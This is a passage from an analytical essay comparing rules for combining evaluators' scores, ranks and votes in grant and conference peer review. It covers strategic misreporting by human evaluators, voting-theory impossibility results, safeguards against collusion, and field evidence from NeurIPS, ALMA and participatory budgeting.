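0.8 × 20 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 3 × 2 = 1.6 + 1.8 = 3.4.

For the whole conference, this is about 104,000 hours instead of 184,000. The simulated selection is also more accurate:

| | Current system | Staged review |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours per paper | 6 | 3.4 |
| Acceptance rate, papers ranked in the true top 3–10% | 74% | 95.5% |
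| Acceptance rate, papers in the true bottom half | 5% | 0.3% |
| Share of the true top quarter accepted | 63% | 81% |

In this model, "true" quality means whatever readers' judgements have in common, so a prejudice that all readers share would count as quality.

Most of the staged procedure's improvement follows from the assumption that a six-minute look at a summary is no noisier than a full review. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate the noise in full reviews from experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, and they get a variance 2.45 times that of quality. Nobody has measured the noise in a six-minute look, so they give it the same variance. Twenty such looks take two hours, the same as one full review, yet in the model they are almost as good as 20 full reviews.

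If the variance in the sorts is three times as large, the procedure still accepts 85.8% of the papers in the true top 3–10%. Twenty looks are then worth roughly seven full reviews, and still take only as long as one. A shorter version, at two hours per paper, finds 63% of the true top quarter, as the current system does, but only 52% when the variance in the sorts is tripled.

Independence is the more doubtful part of the assumption. If a summary leaves out a fatal flaw, all 20 readers will miss it. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, 20 readers would provide only about as much information as three independent ones. Arbuzov and colleagues test a version in which everyone who judges a paper shares part of the error, and the acceptance rate for the top 3–10% falls to 81.5%. But the full reviewers share that error too, so the test does not isolate the effect of information that is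 in the full paper but missing from the summary.

The full reviews add almost nothing in the simulation. With one review per finalist instead of three, the procedure takes 2.2 hours and accepts 95% of the same papers. The reviews are meant to check whether each finalist delivers what its summary promises, and in the model every finalist does.

The simulation also gives a different reason for ranking, which is speed. It treats every reader as equally noisy on every paper, so with the same number of readings, scoring finds slightly more of the true top quarter than sorting does, 83% against 81%. But Arbuzov and colleagues assume that scoring a summary takes 15 minutes, so a paper gets only eight scores in the time that 20 sorts take. With equal hours, scoring finds 76%. The case for sorting therefore depends on its being two and a half times as fast, which is another working figure rather than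 a measurement.

With 20 random sets per paper, the effect of which papers it is grouped with also largely averages out. Averaging a paper's positions works about as well as fitting a Bradley–Terry model to them. The acceptance rate for the top 3–10% of papers is 95.4% with averaging and 95.7% with Bradley–Terry. Bradley–Terry should help more when sets differ in strength, for example because each comes from a single field.

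The sets of ten follow ALMA, where each research team supplies a reviewer who ranks ten other teams' proposals. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) compares five cycles of this system with eight cycles of panels. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, a proposal's ranks typically varied by 2.63 places between reviewers, compared with 2.59 in a simulation based on panel members' independent scores and 2.40 for panels that had discussed the proposals. So reviewers with small batches agreed about as much as panel members did before discussion. If the figures refer to places in a set of ten, that is not much agreement, because ranks drawn at random would vary by 2.9.

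Some conferences and funders have already tried a first stage that takes less reviewing, and Arbuzov and colleagues review the results. At the AI conference AAAI in 2021, each of 7,133 papers first got two full reviews, and the organisers rejected the 37% on which both reviewers confidently recommended rejection. A natural experiment suggested that only 2.9% of these would eventually have been accepted. The US National Science Foundation began asking for four-page preliminary proposals in two of its biology divisions in 2012, and about 75% went no further. Reviewers' workload fell by 26% in one division and 18% in the other, but it also fell by 24% in comparable programmes without this change.

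## Strategic and biased evaluators

The simulations assume that evaluators report what they perceive, but an executive whose own department has submitted a proposal may not. Böttcher and Klingebiel suggest, however, that ranking leaves "little room for gaming". They argue that evaluators give their favourite projects the best chance by ranking all projects in their true order of preference. Under averaging, evaluators could inflate their forecasts for favourites and deflate the others.

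This is true of the favourite itself, since an evaluator who honestly ranks a project first already gives it the maximum of n − 1 points. But the evaluator can still take points from the strongest rival by ranking it last, a tactic called burying.

### Burying a rival

Suppose three evaluators score five projects from 0 to 10, and there is money for two. These are their honest scores:

| Project | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Mean | Rank sum |
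|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8.3 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7.7 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 9 | 6.3 | 8 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.7 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 |

A and B win if everyone is honest, but evaluator 3, whose honest order is C, A, B, D, E, would prefer A and C. By submitting C, A, D, E, B instead, evaluator 3 lowers B's total by two points to 7. C stays at 8, so A and C win. The portfolio's value rises from 14 to 17 by evaluator 3's own scores but falls by 1.3 by the average of everyone's honest scores.

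Evaluator 3 can also gain under the other two rules. Here each evaluator honestly approves the projects they score above 5:

| Rule | B and C, honest reports | B and C after evaluator 3 misreports | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank sum | 9 and 8 points | 7 and 8 points | A and C |
| Averaging | 7.7 and 6.3 | 5.7 and 6.7 | A and C |
| Approval voting | 3 and 2 votes | 2 and 2 votes | A, then B or C by lot |

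Under averaging, evaluator 3 gives C a 10 and B a 0. Under approval voting, evaluator 3 can only withdraw the vote for B, which gives C an even chance of being chosen.

One evaluator can separate two of these projects by at most four rank points, ten units of score or one vote. With three evaluators, that is a third of the largest possible gap under every rule. An evaluator can exaggerate by the difference between this maximum and the gap they would honestly report, which can be large in a long ranking. With 100 projects, an evaluator who honestly ranks two projects next to each other separates them by one point, but could dishonestly separate them by up to 99. Ranking prevents only the unlimited exaggeration that is possible when unrestricted numbers are averaged.

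In Böttcher and Klingebiel's model with β = 0, a project needs roughly 245 points to win one of ten places. If two evaluators rank a project first and the third ranks it last, it gets only 198 points, so any evaluator can block any project by ranking it last. Getting a project selected is harder, because even if one evaluator ranks it first, it still needs an average of about 73 points from the other two.

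Approval voting can give one evaluator even more power. On average, 31 projects get all three votes when everyone is honest. An evaluator who knew which ones could choose the whole portfolio by approving only ten of them. This isn't always harmful. If the evaluators make no errors and one of them approves only the ten best projects, the portfolio is worth 44.6, compared with 25 from a random draw.

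Burying a project also helps weak projects, because those ranked below it move up. If evaluators 1 and 2 retaliate by moving C to last place, the totals are 10 for A, 7 for B, 5 for D and 4 each for C and E. D now beats C, although all three evaluators sincerely prefer C to D.

In *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda*, Teplova and Ianovski describe a ballot that works whenever a voter can manipulate a single-winner election under a scoring rule such as the Borda count. The voter first ranks the candidates they prefer to the current winner, starting with the one that has the most points from other voters, and then ranks the rest from weakest to strongest.

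### Why no rule is immune

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that a better voting rule cannot fully solve this problem. Suppose a rule picks one winner without using chance, at least three options can win, and voters may have any order of preference. If no voter can ever gain by misreporting, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which the same voter always gets their favourite.

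The theorem does not carry over directly to portfolios, because someone's ranking of the projects does not reveal whether they would prefer their first and fourth choices together or their second and third. Ianovski and Wilson (2016) explain this in *Manipulability of consular election rules*. They study two-winner rules that no voter can manipulate to improve either the best or the worst winner by their own ranking. They find that one voter must always get their favourite available pair, unless the rule amounts to two separate elections with different candidates.

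*Voting by Committees under Constraints* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 2005) assumes that a voter values a set of projects at the sum of their separate values, which fits funding better. If an organisation may fund any number of projects, it can hold a separate vote on each, and nobody gains by lying because a vote for one project does not affect another's chances. If the number of places is fixed, the projects compete, and the theorem then implies that dictatorship is the only rule under which nobody can gain by lying, provided that every portfolio of the right size can win and there are more than two such portfolios.

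The organisation could remove any reason to lie by picking one evaluator at random and funding that person's ten favourites. But at β = 0 the portfolio would be worth only about 29, compared with 38.5 from summing honest rankings.

*Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (2022) finds that approval voting is immune to individual manipulation in a setting where voters simply approve or disapprove of each party. But funding evaluators usually have finer preferences. Evaluator 3 approves both B and C but prefers C, which is enough to give them a reason to misreport. Manipulation by groups is even harder to prevent. *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (Caragiannis, LeGrand and colleagues, 2024) proves that if at least two candidates must lose, no rule based on approval ballots can both respect unanimous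 votes and resist manipulation by every coordinated group.

### How often people manipulate

The theorems show that manipulation is possible, but not how common it is. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* uses simulated elections to compare eight rules for choosing one winner. The Borda count, approval voting and range voting, which averages scores on a bounded scale, are among the four rules most vulnerable to strategic voting. This gives little reason to prefer any of these three as a way to encourage honest voting.

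The Borda count is also the most vulnerable of the eight to strategic entry, where someone adds candidates to change who wins. In the example above, suppose C's department submits two extra proposals that every evaluator ranks immediately below C. Evaluator 3 then ranks both above A and B. Even with honest rankings, the totals become 14 for A, 14 for C and 13 for B, so C takes B's place. The extra proposals would not change the winners under averaging or approval voting.

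Laboratory evidence on ranking is mixed. Böttcher and Klingebiel cite Bassi's *Voting systems and strategic manipulation* (2015) to support the point that people may misreport to get projects funded. Bassi's experiment compared the Borda count with approval voting and plurality voting, in which each person votes for one option. Bassi reports that sincere votes were most common under plurality voting and least common under the Borda count, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that ranking discourages gaming.

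Kube and Puppe, in *(When and How) Do Voters Try to Manipulate?*, found surprisingly little manipulation in Borda elections, even among people who knew the others' preferences. Manipulation rose significantly when they also knew how the others had actually voted. *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristics Voting under Four Election Rules* found that people voted strategically when the calculation was easy, including under approval voting, and otherwise used simple rules of thumb or voted sincerely. A funding committee can collect all rankings before anyone sees a colleague's to limit manipulation, but this offers less protection if the members have worked together for years and can guess each other's rankings.

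### Safeguards

The simplest way to protect an average is to bound the scale. Suppose two honest evaluators give a project a mean score of 1. On an unbounded scale, a third can raise the mean to 5 by reporting 13. If scores are capped at 5, that evaluator can raise it only to about 2.3. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of reputation scores for AI agents, points out that limits do not stop an attacker who can submit many maximum ratings. A committee that allows one score per person avoids this problem unless several members collude.

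Bounding the scores doesn't prevent the manipulation in the example, because evaluator 3's scores stay within the scale. Converting each evaluator's scores to z-scores doesn't prevent it either: if evaluator 3 gives C a 10 and B a 0, C still finishes slightly ahead of B.

The median does prevent it, because B's median stays at 8 and C's at 6 however far evaluator 3 marks B down and C up. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show that nobody can move a median closer to their own honest estimate by misreporting, whereas exaggeration often works with an average. But evaluators who want a project to lose may try to push its median below their honest estimate. If the other two give a rival 5 and 9, an evaluator who honestly thinks it deserves 7 can lower the median from 7 to 5 by reporting 0.

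Trimming has a similar weakness. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated conferences in which groups of reviewers gave each other's papers the top score. Each paper had four reviewers, and dropping the highest and lowest scores removed only 31% of a group's advantage in pools of 50. A false top score can help a paper even when it is dropped, because an honest high score might otherwise have been dropped instead.

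Li and colleagues also compared this collusion with sabotage, in which reviewers marked down rivals. For every 1% of reviews that were dishonest, collusion changed 4.4% of the accepted list and sabotage changed 0.7%. Sabotaging one paper frees a place, but in a large conference the saboteur can't control who gets it. Sabotage is much more likely to benefit the saboteur in a small committee with one close rival, like B in the example.

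Random assignment protects large pools because a paper rarely reaches an ally of its author. In a simulated conference with 10,000 reviewers, a group of 20 gained acceptance through collusion for only 0.24% of its papers. But many conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want to read, and when the simulation granted 30% of allies' bids, the figure rose to 71%. Random assignment offers no protection if every evaluator reads every project. In Böttcher and Klingebiel's random batches, an evaluator has a one-in-ten chance of receiving a given project they favour. Matching projects to experts could raise that chance, since people often have friends and rivals in their own field.

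A conflict-of-interest rule could stop evaluator 3 from scoring C. C's mean would then be 5, and B would keep its place with 5.7 even if evaluator 3 gave it a 0. But the rule also discards evaluator 3's honest opinion of C and leaves evaluator 3 free to mark down C's rivals.

When the evaluators are themselves applicants, the organisation can remove this incentive by dividing them into two halves. Each half judges the other's projects and has a fixed number of places, so no evaluator's scores can affect their own chances. Fixing the numbers makes little difference to the outcome if the division is random. With 100 projects and ten places, funding the best five from each half yields 44.1 out of a possible 44.6. Evaluators could still favour friends in the other half.

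Organisations can also look for suspicious scores. In the simulated peer review of *CABAL* (2026), colluding reviewers scored their allies' papers about two points higher than honest reviewers did. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) uses such disagreements to identify colluders, including those who change scores only near the acceptance line. This method would be risky in a small committee with varied expertise. At β = 5, three honest evaluators can easily differ by far more than two points on the same project, and the one who disagrees with the other two may be the expert.

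### Biases that evaluators sincerely hold

Honest evaluators can also be biased, for example against novel work or certain applicants. If their biases are independent, averaging reduces them as it reduces random errors. A median can remove a bias that only one of three evaluators holds, but combining their judgements preserves a bias that all three share.

Suppose half of the 100 projects in Böttcher and Klingebiel's model are novel, and evaluators make no error except to mark every novel project down by 2. With money for ten, nearly all the winners are conventional, and the portfolio is worth about 40 instead of 44.6. Averaging and the rank sum give the same result because everyone submits the same biased list. (Approval voting actually improves from 25 to about 29, because the bias removes weak novel projects from the random draw.)

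No rule can correct this bias using the evaluations alone, because the scores would be the same if the evaluators were unbiased and novel projects really were worth 2 less. Dietrich and List note that when evaluators tend to overestimate or underestimate, a suitably chosen quantile can do better than the median, but choosing it requires knowing the direction and strength of the bias.

A quota is one way to use outside knowledge. If the organisation knows that novel and conventional projects are equally good overall, it can reserve five places for each and get a portfolio worth 44.1. But if the novel projects are worth 2 less, the same quota lowers the portfolio's value from about 39 to 34.

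Boehmer, Celis and colleagues (2023), in *Subset Selection Based On Multiple Rankings in the Presence of Bias*, study how many rankings such a quota needs to work well. In their main model, each evaluator's unbiased value for a project is its underlying worth multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. Bias multiplies the value of every project from a disadvantaged group by θ, also between 0 and 1. Evaluators rank the projects by these biased values, and the organisation selects the highest-scoring set that meets the quota. The aim is to come close to the best score any set could get from the unbiased rankings.

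The number of evaluators that guarantees this grows with θ^(−2) under the Borda count, but with θ^(−2(n−1)) if the organisation counts only first choices. Both bounds also include a factor that grows more slowly with the number of projects. With ten projects (n = 10) and θ = 0.5, θ^(−2) is 4 and θ^(−2(n−1)) is about 262,000. The Chamberlin–Courant rule, which judges a set by each evaluator's favourite project in it, has the same exponential bound as counting first choices.

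For example, suppose one disadvantaged project competes with nine others of equal worth. With θ = 0.5, an evaluator ranks it first on one ballot in 5,120, instead of one in ten. First choices therefore provide almost no information about how it compares with other disadvantaged projects. Under the Borda count, it still gets an average of 2.25 points per ballot, half of what it would get without bias, so every ballot provides some information.

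Böttcher and Klingebiel cite this work as evidence that ranking tolerates biased inputs and needs fewer evaluators than other methods. But the work only compares ways of scoring rankings. It does not compare ranking with averaging or approval voting, and its results depend on the quota and the kind of bias. In a second model, where bias swaps disadvantaged projects with advantaged ones ranked below them, Boehmer and colleagues derive the same theoretical bounds for all three rules, although the Borda count still does better than first choices in their simulations.

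## Evidence from real evaluators

The simulations calculate ranks and votes from an evaluator's estimates. Real evaluators have to produce the ranks or votes themselves, and the form of the question may change how well they judge. In *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, Gelauff and Goel (2024) distinguish elicitation, which is what a voting method asks of people, from aggregation, which is how an organiser combines their answers. The rank sum is an aggregation method, so an organisation can apply it to rankings that evaluators wrote themselves or to rankings derived from their scores, and people may be better at scoring than at ranking.

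### Scoring ideas and ranking them

In an online experiment, Cui, Kumar Pm and Gonçalves (2019, *Scoring vs. Ranking*) compared having evaluators score every idea, for example from 0 to 10, with having them put all the ideas in order. With eight ideas to judge, scoring was more likely to select the best ones, even when the ranking allowed ties. With three ideas, the two methods did about equally well.

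In the experiment, scoring was ahead on the longer list but not on the shorter one. Böttcher and Klingebiel's model does not predict this pattern. In the model, one evaluator's scores and ranks always select the same projects, because both come from the same estimates. When several evaluators with the same expertise pick one project from a short list, averaging scores has an advantage, but it disappears as the list grows to about ten projects.

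Effort is a more likely explanation. A ranking of three ideas implies three pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of eight implies 28. Cui and colleagues also gave participants more information about the ideas, which significantly improved ranking but made no difference to scoring. They propose that the information prompts people to put more effort into evaluating the ideas, and they measured effort by the time people took.

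This is a problem for anyone who wants executives to rank 100 proposals. Böttcher and Klingebiel suggest that evaluators see and score each proposal separately, and that the organisation then convert the scores into ranks. The rank sum still limits the effect of a wild estimate, and nobody has to hold 100 proposals in mind at once. They also recommend adding up the ranks by formula, citing work by Chun and Larrick (2022) suggesting that people who read a ranking sometimes use it only to separate the top candidates from the rest.

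Converting scores into ranks loses little if the scale has enough points. Suppose an evaluator spreads 100 projects evenly over a ten-point scale, and each group of ten tied projects shares the average of its ten places. The resulting ranking has a correlation of 0.995 with the complete one, compared with 0.87 for a ballot that approves the top half.

### Ballots for city budgets

*Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, 2023) compared six ballot formats with 1,800 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant used one format to vote on projects from one of four real participatory budgeting elections. The formats included scoring the projects, approving five of them, ranking them by value and ranking them by value for money.

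Rey and Maly (2023), in *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*, summarise the results. People needed about the same time for every format except ranking by value for money, which took significantly longer. Their own ratings of how easy the formats were gave the same picture, and approving five projects did slightly better than the other formats on every measure. So a plain ranking cost voters about as much time as a set of scores. The slow format is the one that Ge and colleagues' knapsack method relies on when projects differ in cost. (An earlier study had found value-for-money comparisons less demanding than other formats, so this result may depend on how the organiser asks the question.)

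The experiment measured effort rather than accuracy, because residents want different things and there is no correct budget to compare their votes with. The same is true of the data Gelauff and Goel collected from real elections, mostly in the United States, on a voting platform run by Stanford University. Unlike paid participants in an experiment, these voters had a stake in the result.

In 31 of these elections, voters had ranked their favourite projects. Gelauff and Goel counted the same ballots in several ways. To simulate approval voting, they assumed that a voter with three approvals would have approved their three top-ranked projects. They then compared the resulting budgets by cosine similarity. If two budgets fund the same number of equally expensive projects, their cosine similarity is the share of projects they have in common.

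| Approvals per voter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the rank sum's budget | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

With three approvals per voter, the two rules funded almost the same projects. The outcome is very different in a committee of three, where dozens of projects can tie with three votes each. Each of these elections had at least 100 ballots, so vote totals can separate the projects much more finely. The voters also ranked only a few projects each, and a rank sum that treats all unranked projects alike is close to an approval count.

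Gelauff and Goel also tested whether people approve the projects they would rank highest. In 11 elections, some voters first approved projects on the official ballot and then ranked projects on a second ballot for research. The researchers cut each ranking down to the number of projects the voter had approved, so the two lists would match if voters approved their highest-ranked projects. They then compared the most expensive project on each list. In ten of the 11 elections, the approval ballot had the costlier one more often than the shortened ranking did. The difference in cost averaged 1.2% of the available budget and was statistically significant in three elections.

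Gelauff and Goel suggest that the extra step of ranking projects leads voters to weigh cost differently. The effect is small, but it contradicts the assumption that votes and ranks summarise the same estimates. An organisation that changes its form from "approve" to "rank" may change what its evaluators consider as well as how it counts their answers.

Longer ballots took voters more time, but Gelauff and Goel found no sign that ranking took longer than approving or led more voters to abandon the ballot. However, voters ranked only a handful of favourites. The platform's organisers often ask voters to rank far fewer projects than are on the ballot, because they consider a full ranking burdensome.

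### Reviewers who scored and then ranked

In 2016, NeurIPS, then called NIPS, asked the same experts for both scores and ranks. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) reports that 3,242 reviewers wrote 13,674 reviews of 2,425 papers, or about four reviews per reviewer. They scored each paper they reviewed from 1 to 5 on quality, novelty, impact and clarity. Before the conference announced its decisions, it asked them to rank those papers, and 2,189 did so. The rankings did not affect which papers it accepted.

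Over 30% of all pairs were tied in these scores. Ties were 10–15% more common among the 568 accepted papers and the 568 best-scoring rejected ones, where the conference most needed to tell papers apart.

A ranking forces reviewers to choose between papers they have scored equally. If they had guessed, two reviewers of the same pair of papers should have agreed less often in their rankings than in their scores. Shah and colleagues found about the same level of agreement in both. Although a third of the reviewers had not sent a ranking, the rankings provided 696 cases in which two reviewers had compared the same two papers, while the scores provided between 513 and 572 once ties were excluded. With samples of this size, a difference of less than about five percentage points would be hard to detect, but the extra comparisons do seem to have carried some information.

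This result is more favourable to ranking than the one Cui and colleagues obtained, and differences between the tasks could explain why. The reviewers here were experts who had already read and scored the papers, and most had only a few to rank.

Some of the rankings contradicted the reviews. In 55 cases, a reviewer scored one paper higher than another on all four criteria but ranked it lower. In 349 cases, a reviewer ranked a paper in which they had reported a "fatal flaw" above one in which they had reported none. These 349 cases came from 176 people, 8% of those who sent rankings. Shah and colleagues suggest that either the reviews were careless or the four criteria left out something that mattered to the reviewers. They recommend collecting both scores and an overall ranking, partly because organisers could use such contradictions to find reviews to check.

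The scores also show how hard it is to set a common threshold. The instructions defined a 3 as good enough for a conference poster and reserved scores of 3 or more for the top 30% of submissions. Reviewers gave a 3 or more in 55% to 65% of cases, depending on the criterion. If these scores had counted as approvals, the average reviewer would have approved more than twice the share of papers that the conference could accept. An approval threshold near the funding line is a good idea in theory, but these reviewers set theirs much too low even with a written definition.

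The five-point scale was also too short to yield good ranks. For quality, 83% of the scores were 2 or 3. If an evaluator gave 100 projects the five scores in the same proportions, the resulting ranking would correlate at 0.92 with a complete ranking. That is closer to the correlation for a ballot approving half the projects (0.87) than to that for an evenly used ten-point scale (0.995).

Shah and colleagues also tested where in the ranking reviewers stop agreeing. They ordered the papers by mean score, removed some from the top or the bottom, and checked how often two reviewers preferred the same paper of a pair. When they removed the bottom 70%, the reviewers agreed in at most 51% of the remaining cases, about as often as they would by chance. The test probably exaggerates the disagreement, because a paper can get into the top 30% when one reviewer's high score makes up for another's low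 one, and the test then counts those scores as disagreement. Even so, much of the agreement seems to be about which papers are weak, which is of limited use to a funder who has to choose among the strong ones.

### Giving the same papers to a second committee

To measure disagreement, NeurIPS had two independent committees review a sample of its submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. Both times, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. Arbuzov and colleagues report that the committees' mean scores correlated at 0.55 across the 166 papers with scores from both committees in 2014, and that the 2021 comparison covered 882 papers.

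If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, their lists would have shared about a quarter of their papers. An overlap of one half is therefore only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The evaluators in Böttcher and Klingebiel's model are more consistent than this. With all three at position 5, the mean scores of two separate committees would correlate at 0.75. If each committee selected a quarter of the projects by average score, their selections would overlap by about 70%. The grant reviews that Forscher and colleagues studied also suggest that real reviewers are noisier than the model's evaluators.

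The rank sum gains its advantage when noise differs between projects or between evaluators; more noise alone does not favour it. A correlation or an overlap shows how large the errors are overall, but not whether they are larger for unfamiliar papers. To find that out, researchers would need many independent scores for each paper, and even with ten, an estimate of one paper's noise is typically wrong by about a quarter.

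The two 2021 committees agreed least about the best papers. Each chose between 25 and 29 papers for a spotlight or a talk, and only three papers were on both lists. Lists chosen at random would have shared about one. The chairs, who are senior reviewers, made these choices using their own judgement. If each committee had instead taken the papers with the highest mean scores, the two lists would have shared about a quarter of their papers, more than twice as many.

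That is some evidence for adding up evaluations by formula. But a choice that is harder to repeat is not necessarily worse, and the chairs may have been looking for qualities that the scores did not measure.

### Agreement and accuracy

Committees can agree with each other and still choose poorly. Suppose that every evaluator in Böttcher and Klingebiel's model relies on the same market report, whose errors about projects have a standard deviation of 5. Any two committees would then select the same ten projects out of 100, a portfolio worth only about 24. Three evaluators at position 5 who judge independently and average their estimates select a portfolio worth 37.5, but a second committee with the same expertise would choose only about 46% of the same projects. By the standard of the NeurIPS experiments, which is agreement between committees, relying on the shared report would look perfect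 and judging independently would look poor.

Most field evidence on evaluation measures agreement of this kind. At the ALMA observatory, applicants who rank one another's proposals agree about as much as panel members did before discussion. Carpenter and Corvillón also found that, over more than 8,000 proposals, the applicants' rankings reproduced the systematic trends in the panels' choices. This suggests that ALMA could replace the panels with applicants without changing the results much. It does not show that either system finds the best science, because applicants who reproduce a panel's trends would also reproduce its prejudices. Arbuzov and colleagues add that ALMA introduced ranking by applicants and began hiding applicants' and reviewers' identities from each other at the same time, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes.

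The Volkswagen Foundation tried a similar method alongside its usual panel review. Applicants reviewed other proposals in the same funding call, and the panel judged the same proposals. The Research on Research Institute, which ran the comparison with the foundation, found some overlap between the two sets of results, according to Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (2025). The comparison cannot show which method was right where the results differed.

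Agreement also depends heavily on how it is measured. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes a trial in which two simplified panels judged proposals from a national funder's live round. Their decisions matched the official ones in 72% to 74% of cases, and the simpler process could have cut costs by 34% to 78%. These match rates include every proposal that both sides rejected. If each process had funded one proposal in five, random decisions would have matched 68% of the time, and a 73% match would mean that the two lists of funded proposals shared only about a third of their entries. The NeurIPS committees, which shared about half of their accepted papers, made the same decision on roughly 75% of submissions.

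In *Designing grant-review panels for better funding decisions*, Feliciani, Morreau and colleagues (2022) simulate panels that follow the procedures of a national science funding agency. Because the true quality of the proposals is unknown, they count a panel's choice as correct if it agrees with the choice of an elite panel. Panels made more correct choices when their members could use more grades and when the procedure for combining the grades could distinguish more finely between proposals. Both results count against yes-or-no votes and are consistent with Böttcher and Klingebiel's findings.

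Differences in how strictly members graded did little harm, which surprised Feliciani and colleagues. This suggests that funders need not worry too much about harsh and generous graders, although the NIPS reviewers' scores show that written definitions of the grades do not guarantee a common standard. Feliciani and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for further research. An elite panel is also a debatable benchmark, since it may have its own tastes, and a procedure that matched its choices perfectly would reproduce them.

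The way a meeting runs can also lead evaluators to share errors. *The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions* examines several rounds of funding at a professional service firm, where panels of senior staff chose research and development projects. The firm put the projects in an order unrelated to their merit, such as alphabetically by the applicant's surname, yet a project was less likely to get money if the panel had just funded the one before it. The effect was stronger later in the meeting.

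This may be because a project looks weaker next to a good one, because panel members feel that two successes in a row are unlikely, or because they are trying to keep their funding decisions in balance.

If every evaluator sees the projects in the same order, they are all likely to undervalue the same ones, and no rule can remove this error. Böttcher and Klingebiel therefore suggest giving each evaluator a different order, which is easy online but impossible in a meeting. Order would then affect different projects for different evaluators, and combining their judgements would reduce these errors as it does other independent errors.

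### What became of the projects

The best test of a selection rule is what the projects later achieve, but organisations rarely learn what happened to the ones they rejected. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* uses unusually detailed records from the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Between 2 and 18 reviewers, with a median of ten, scored each application from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.1, and the average score determined which applications were funded. The study covers only the 227 applications that were funded, out of 2,063.

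Looking only at funded projects makes scores seem less informative than they are. If scores and later success were normally distributed and had a correlation of 0.5 across all applications, the correlation among the 11% with the best scores would be only about 0.23, because the scores of these funded applications are so similar. Scores could therefore be weakly related to citations among funded projects even if reviewers are quite good at recognising bad projects.

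The problem is worse for a comparison of rules, which depends entirely on the projects the rules disagree on. Suppose a company funds ten projects by averaging scores, and the rank sum would have replaced two of them. The company will find out how those two turned out, but not how their replacements would have done, so it can't tell from its own records whether it would have gained by switching.

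No field study appears to compare averaging, the rank sum and approval voting by the later value of the projects they select. Models of the question are also scarce in research on peer review. *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* covers 44 modelling papers, four of which compare ways of combining reviewers' assessments. Böttcher and Klingebiel call for adding ranking to behavioural studies of aggregation, such as one by Niederberger and colleagues (2023).

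Ordinary funding records are also a poor substitute for an experiment, because the outcomes reflect panel discussion as well as the rule for combining scores. Many funders combine evaluations with simple averages, quintiles or medians, according to *Assessing the potential of a Bayesian ranking*, but their panels then meet, and the final scores can differ considerably from those members gave beforehand.

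An organisation could test the rules properly by collecting fine-grained scores from every evaluator and working out which projects each rule would select. It would fund the projects that every rule selected. It could draw lots among those that only some rules selected, so that some of each rule's choices in this group were funded and others were not. This would compare ways of combining scores, but comparing scoring, ranking and voting as ways of collecting evaluations would need a separate group of evaluators for each.

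How long such a test would take depends on which rules it compared. In Böttcher and Klingebiel's model with β = 0 and a budget for ten projects, the rank sum leads averaging by about one unit. If each rule picked two projects that the other did not, and the true quality of these projects had a standard deviation of 2, the difference in total quality between the two portfolios would have a standard deviation of about four units across funding rounds. An organisation that could observe both portfolios in full would then need about 125 rounds for an 80% chance of detecting the lead. Averaging leads approval voting by about nine units, so half a dozen rounds might be enough to detect that lead, even if the two rules disagreed about seven of their ten projects.

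Scientific conferences have an advantage here because authors often publish rejected papers elsewhere, where they can still collect citations. Wang used this to study papers that ICLR had rejected. The NIPS 2016 reviewers provided both scores and ranks, so researchers could reconstruct which papers each rule would have accepted and compare their later citations. This comparison would include rejected papers, but it would be imperfect because acceptance at a famous conference probably attracts citations, and citations are only a rough measure of quality.
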